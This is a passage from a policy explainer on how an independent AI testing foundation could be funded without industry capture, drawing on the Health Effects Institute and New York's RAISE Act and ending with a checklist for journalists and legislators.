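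The companies would still provide 75 percent of the income, so an official could still guess what they would like. If all six left together, the reserve would last six months, as long as $18 million would have lasted in the original design. Six rivals are less likely than three to agree on a walkout, but they might if a test threatened all of them.

The federal money is the least certain part of the design. The EPIC Act's limit of $1.25 million would leave the foundation $4.75 million short of the $6 million it needs from Congress. Its non-industry income would be $5.25 million, too little even for the specifications, so it would have to write fewer of them and drop the protected tests. A larger appropriation would help only if Congress did not take the money from the AI testing centre's own budget.

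Government and industry have funded research together before. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had poor relations, and each side used science to defend its position, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The EPA's head and the companies' chief executives therefore planned the institute as a shared research body. It opened in 1980 with an independent board and balanced core funding from the two sides. Independent experts select and review its research, according to its *About HEI* page.

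This is the institute's own account of its independence, but the structure has lasted for more than 40 years. The institute differs from an AI standards body in two ways. It studies what pollution does to people and leaves emission limits to government, and the vehicle makers already had a legal duty to pay for testing, so joining was partly a way to meet it.

AI developers will soon have a small duty of that kind in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, includes a section on disclosure by large frontier developers. These developers must also pay assessments to cover the state oversight office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The assessments will not pay for a shared testing body, but they will show whether a government can define who owes such a fee and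 collect it. A federal version would remove the danger of companies walking out together.

### A checklist for journalists and legislators

Under the EPIC Act, the annual report would name donors but might not include the amounts they gave. The public version of a charity's tax return generally shows the size of each large gift but can omit the donors' names. If there are only a few donors, a reader can often combine the two documents to work out who gave what.

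The tax return also allows a simple test of independence:

months of cover = (savings free of donors' restrictions ÷ largest donor's yearly gift) × 12

A foundation that receives $12 million a year from one donor and has $6 million in unrestricted savings could replace that donor's money for six months. Computing credits need a separate check, because the IRS tells charities to exclude donated services and the free use of equipment from the contributions they count towards public support.

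A warning sign in the table is a reason to ask the foundation for an explanation, but it does not prove capture. A missing document is also a warning sign, because the foundation or its agency could have published it.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the largest donor give? | Names in the annual report, amounts in the tax return | The gift is larger than the whole budget for evaluations |
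| How long could the foundation manage without that donor? | Balance sheet in the tax return | Less than 18 months of cover |
| Who pays for specifications? | Audited accounts | Specifications cost more than non-industry income, or have no separate account |
| How broad is the support? | Public support percentage in the tax return, from the sixth year | Below a third, and falling |
| Do donors sell to the foundation? | The tax return's list of highest-paid contractors | A donor or its cloud business is on the list |
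| What help came free? | Annual report and gift agreements | Computing or model access with no stated value or conditions |
| Did the best-ranked applicant win? | Reviewers' rankings and award notices | The foundation passed over the top team or reopened the competition without giving reasons |
| Who helped to plan the test? | Workshop records and minutes of open sessions | Donors or the eventual winner took part, and the records appeared after the call |
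| Could the test find a bad result? | Funding call or test protocol | Too few attempts to reveal a rare but dangerous ability |
| Who paid the testers? | List of fellows, their funders and any waivers | A fellow tested her sponsor's model or a rival's |
| Did every planned test lead to a report? | Register of tests | Overdue reports, especially after a donor left |
| Which needs went unfunded? | The agency's list of needs, compared with the annual report | The same subjects go without money year after year |
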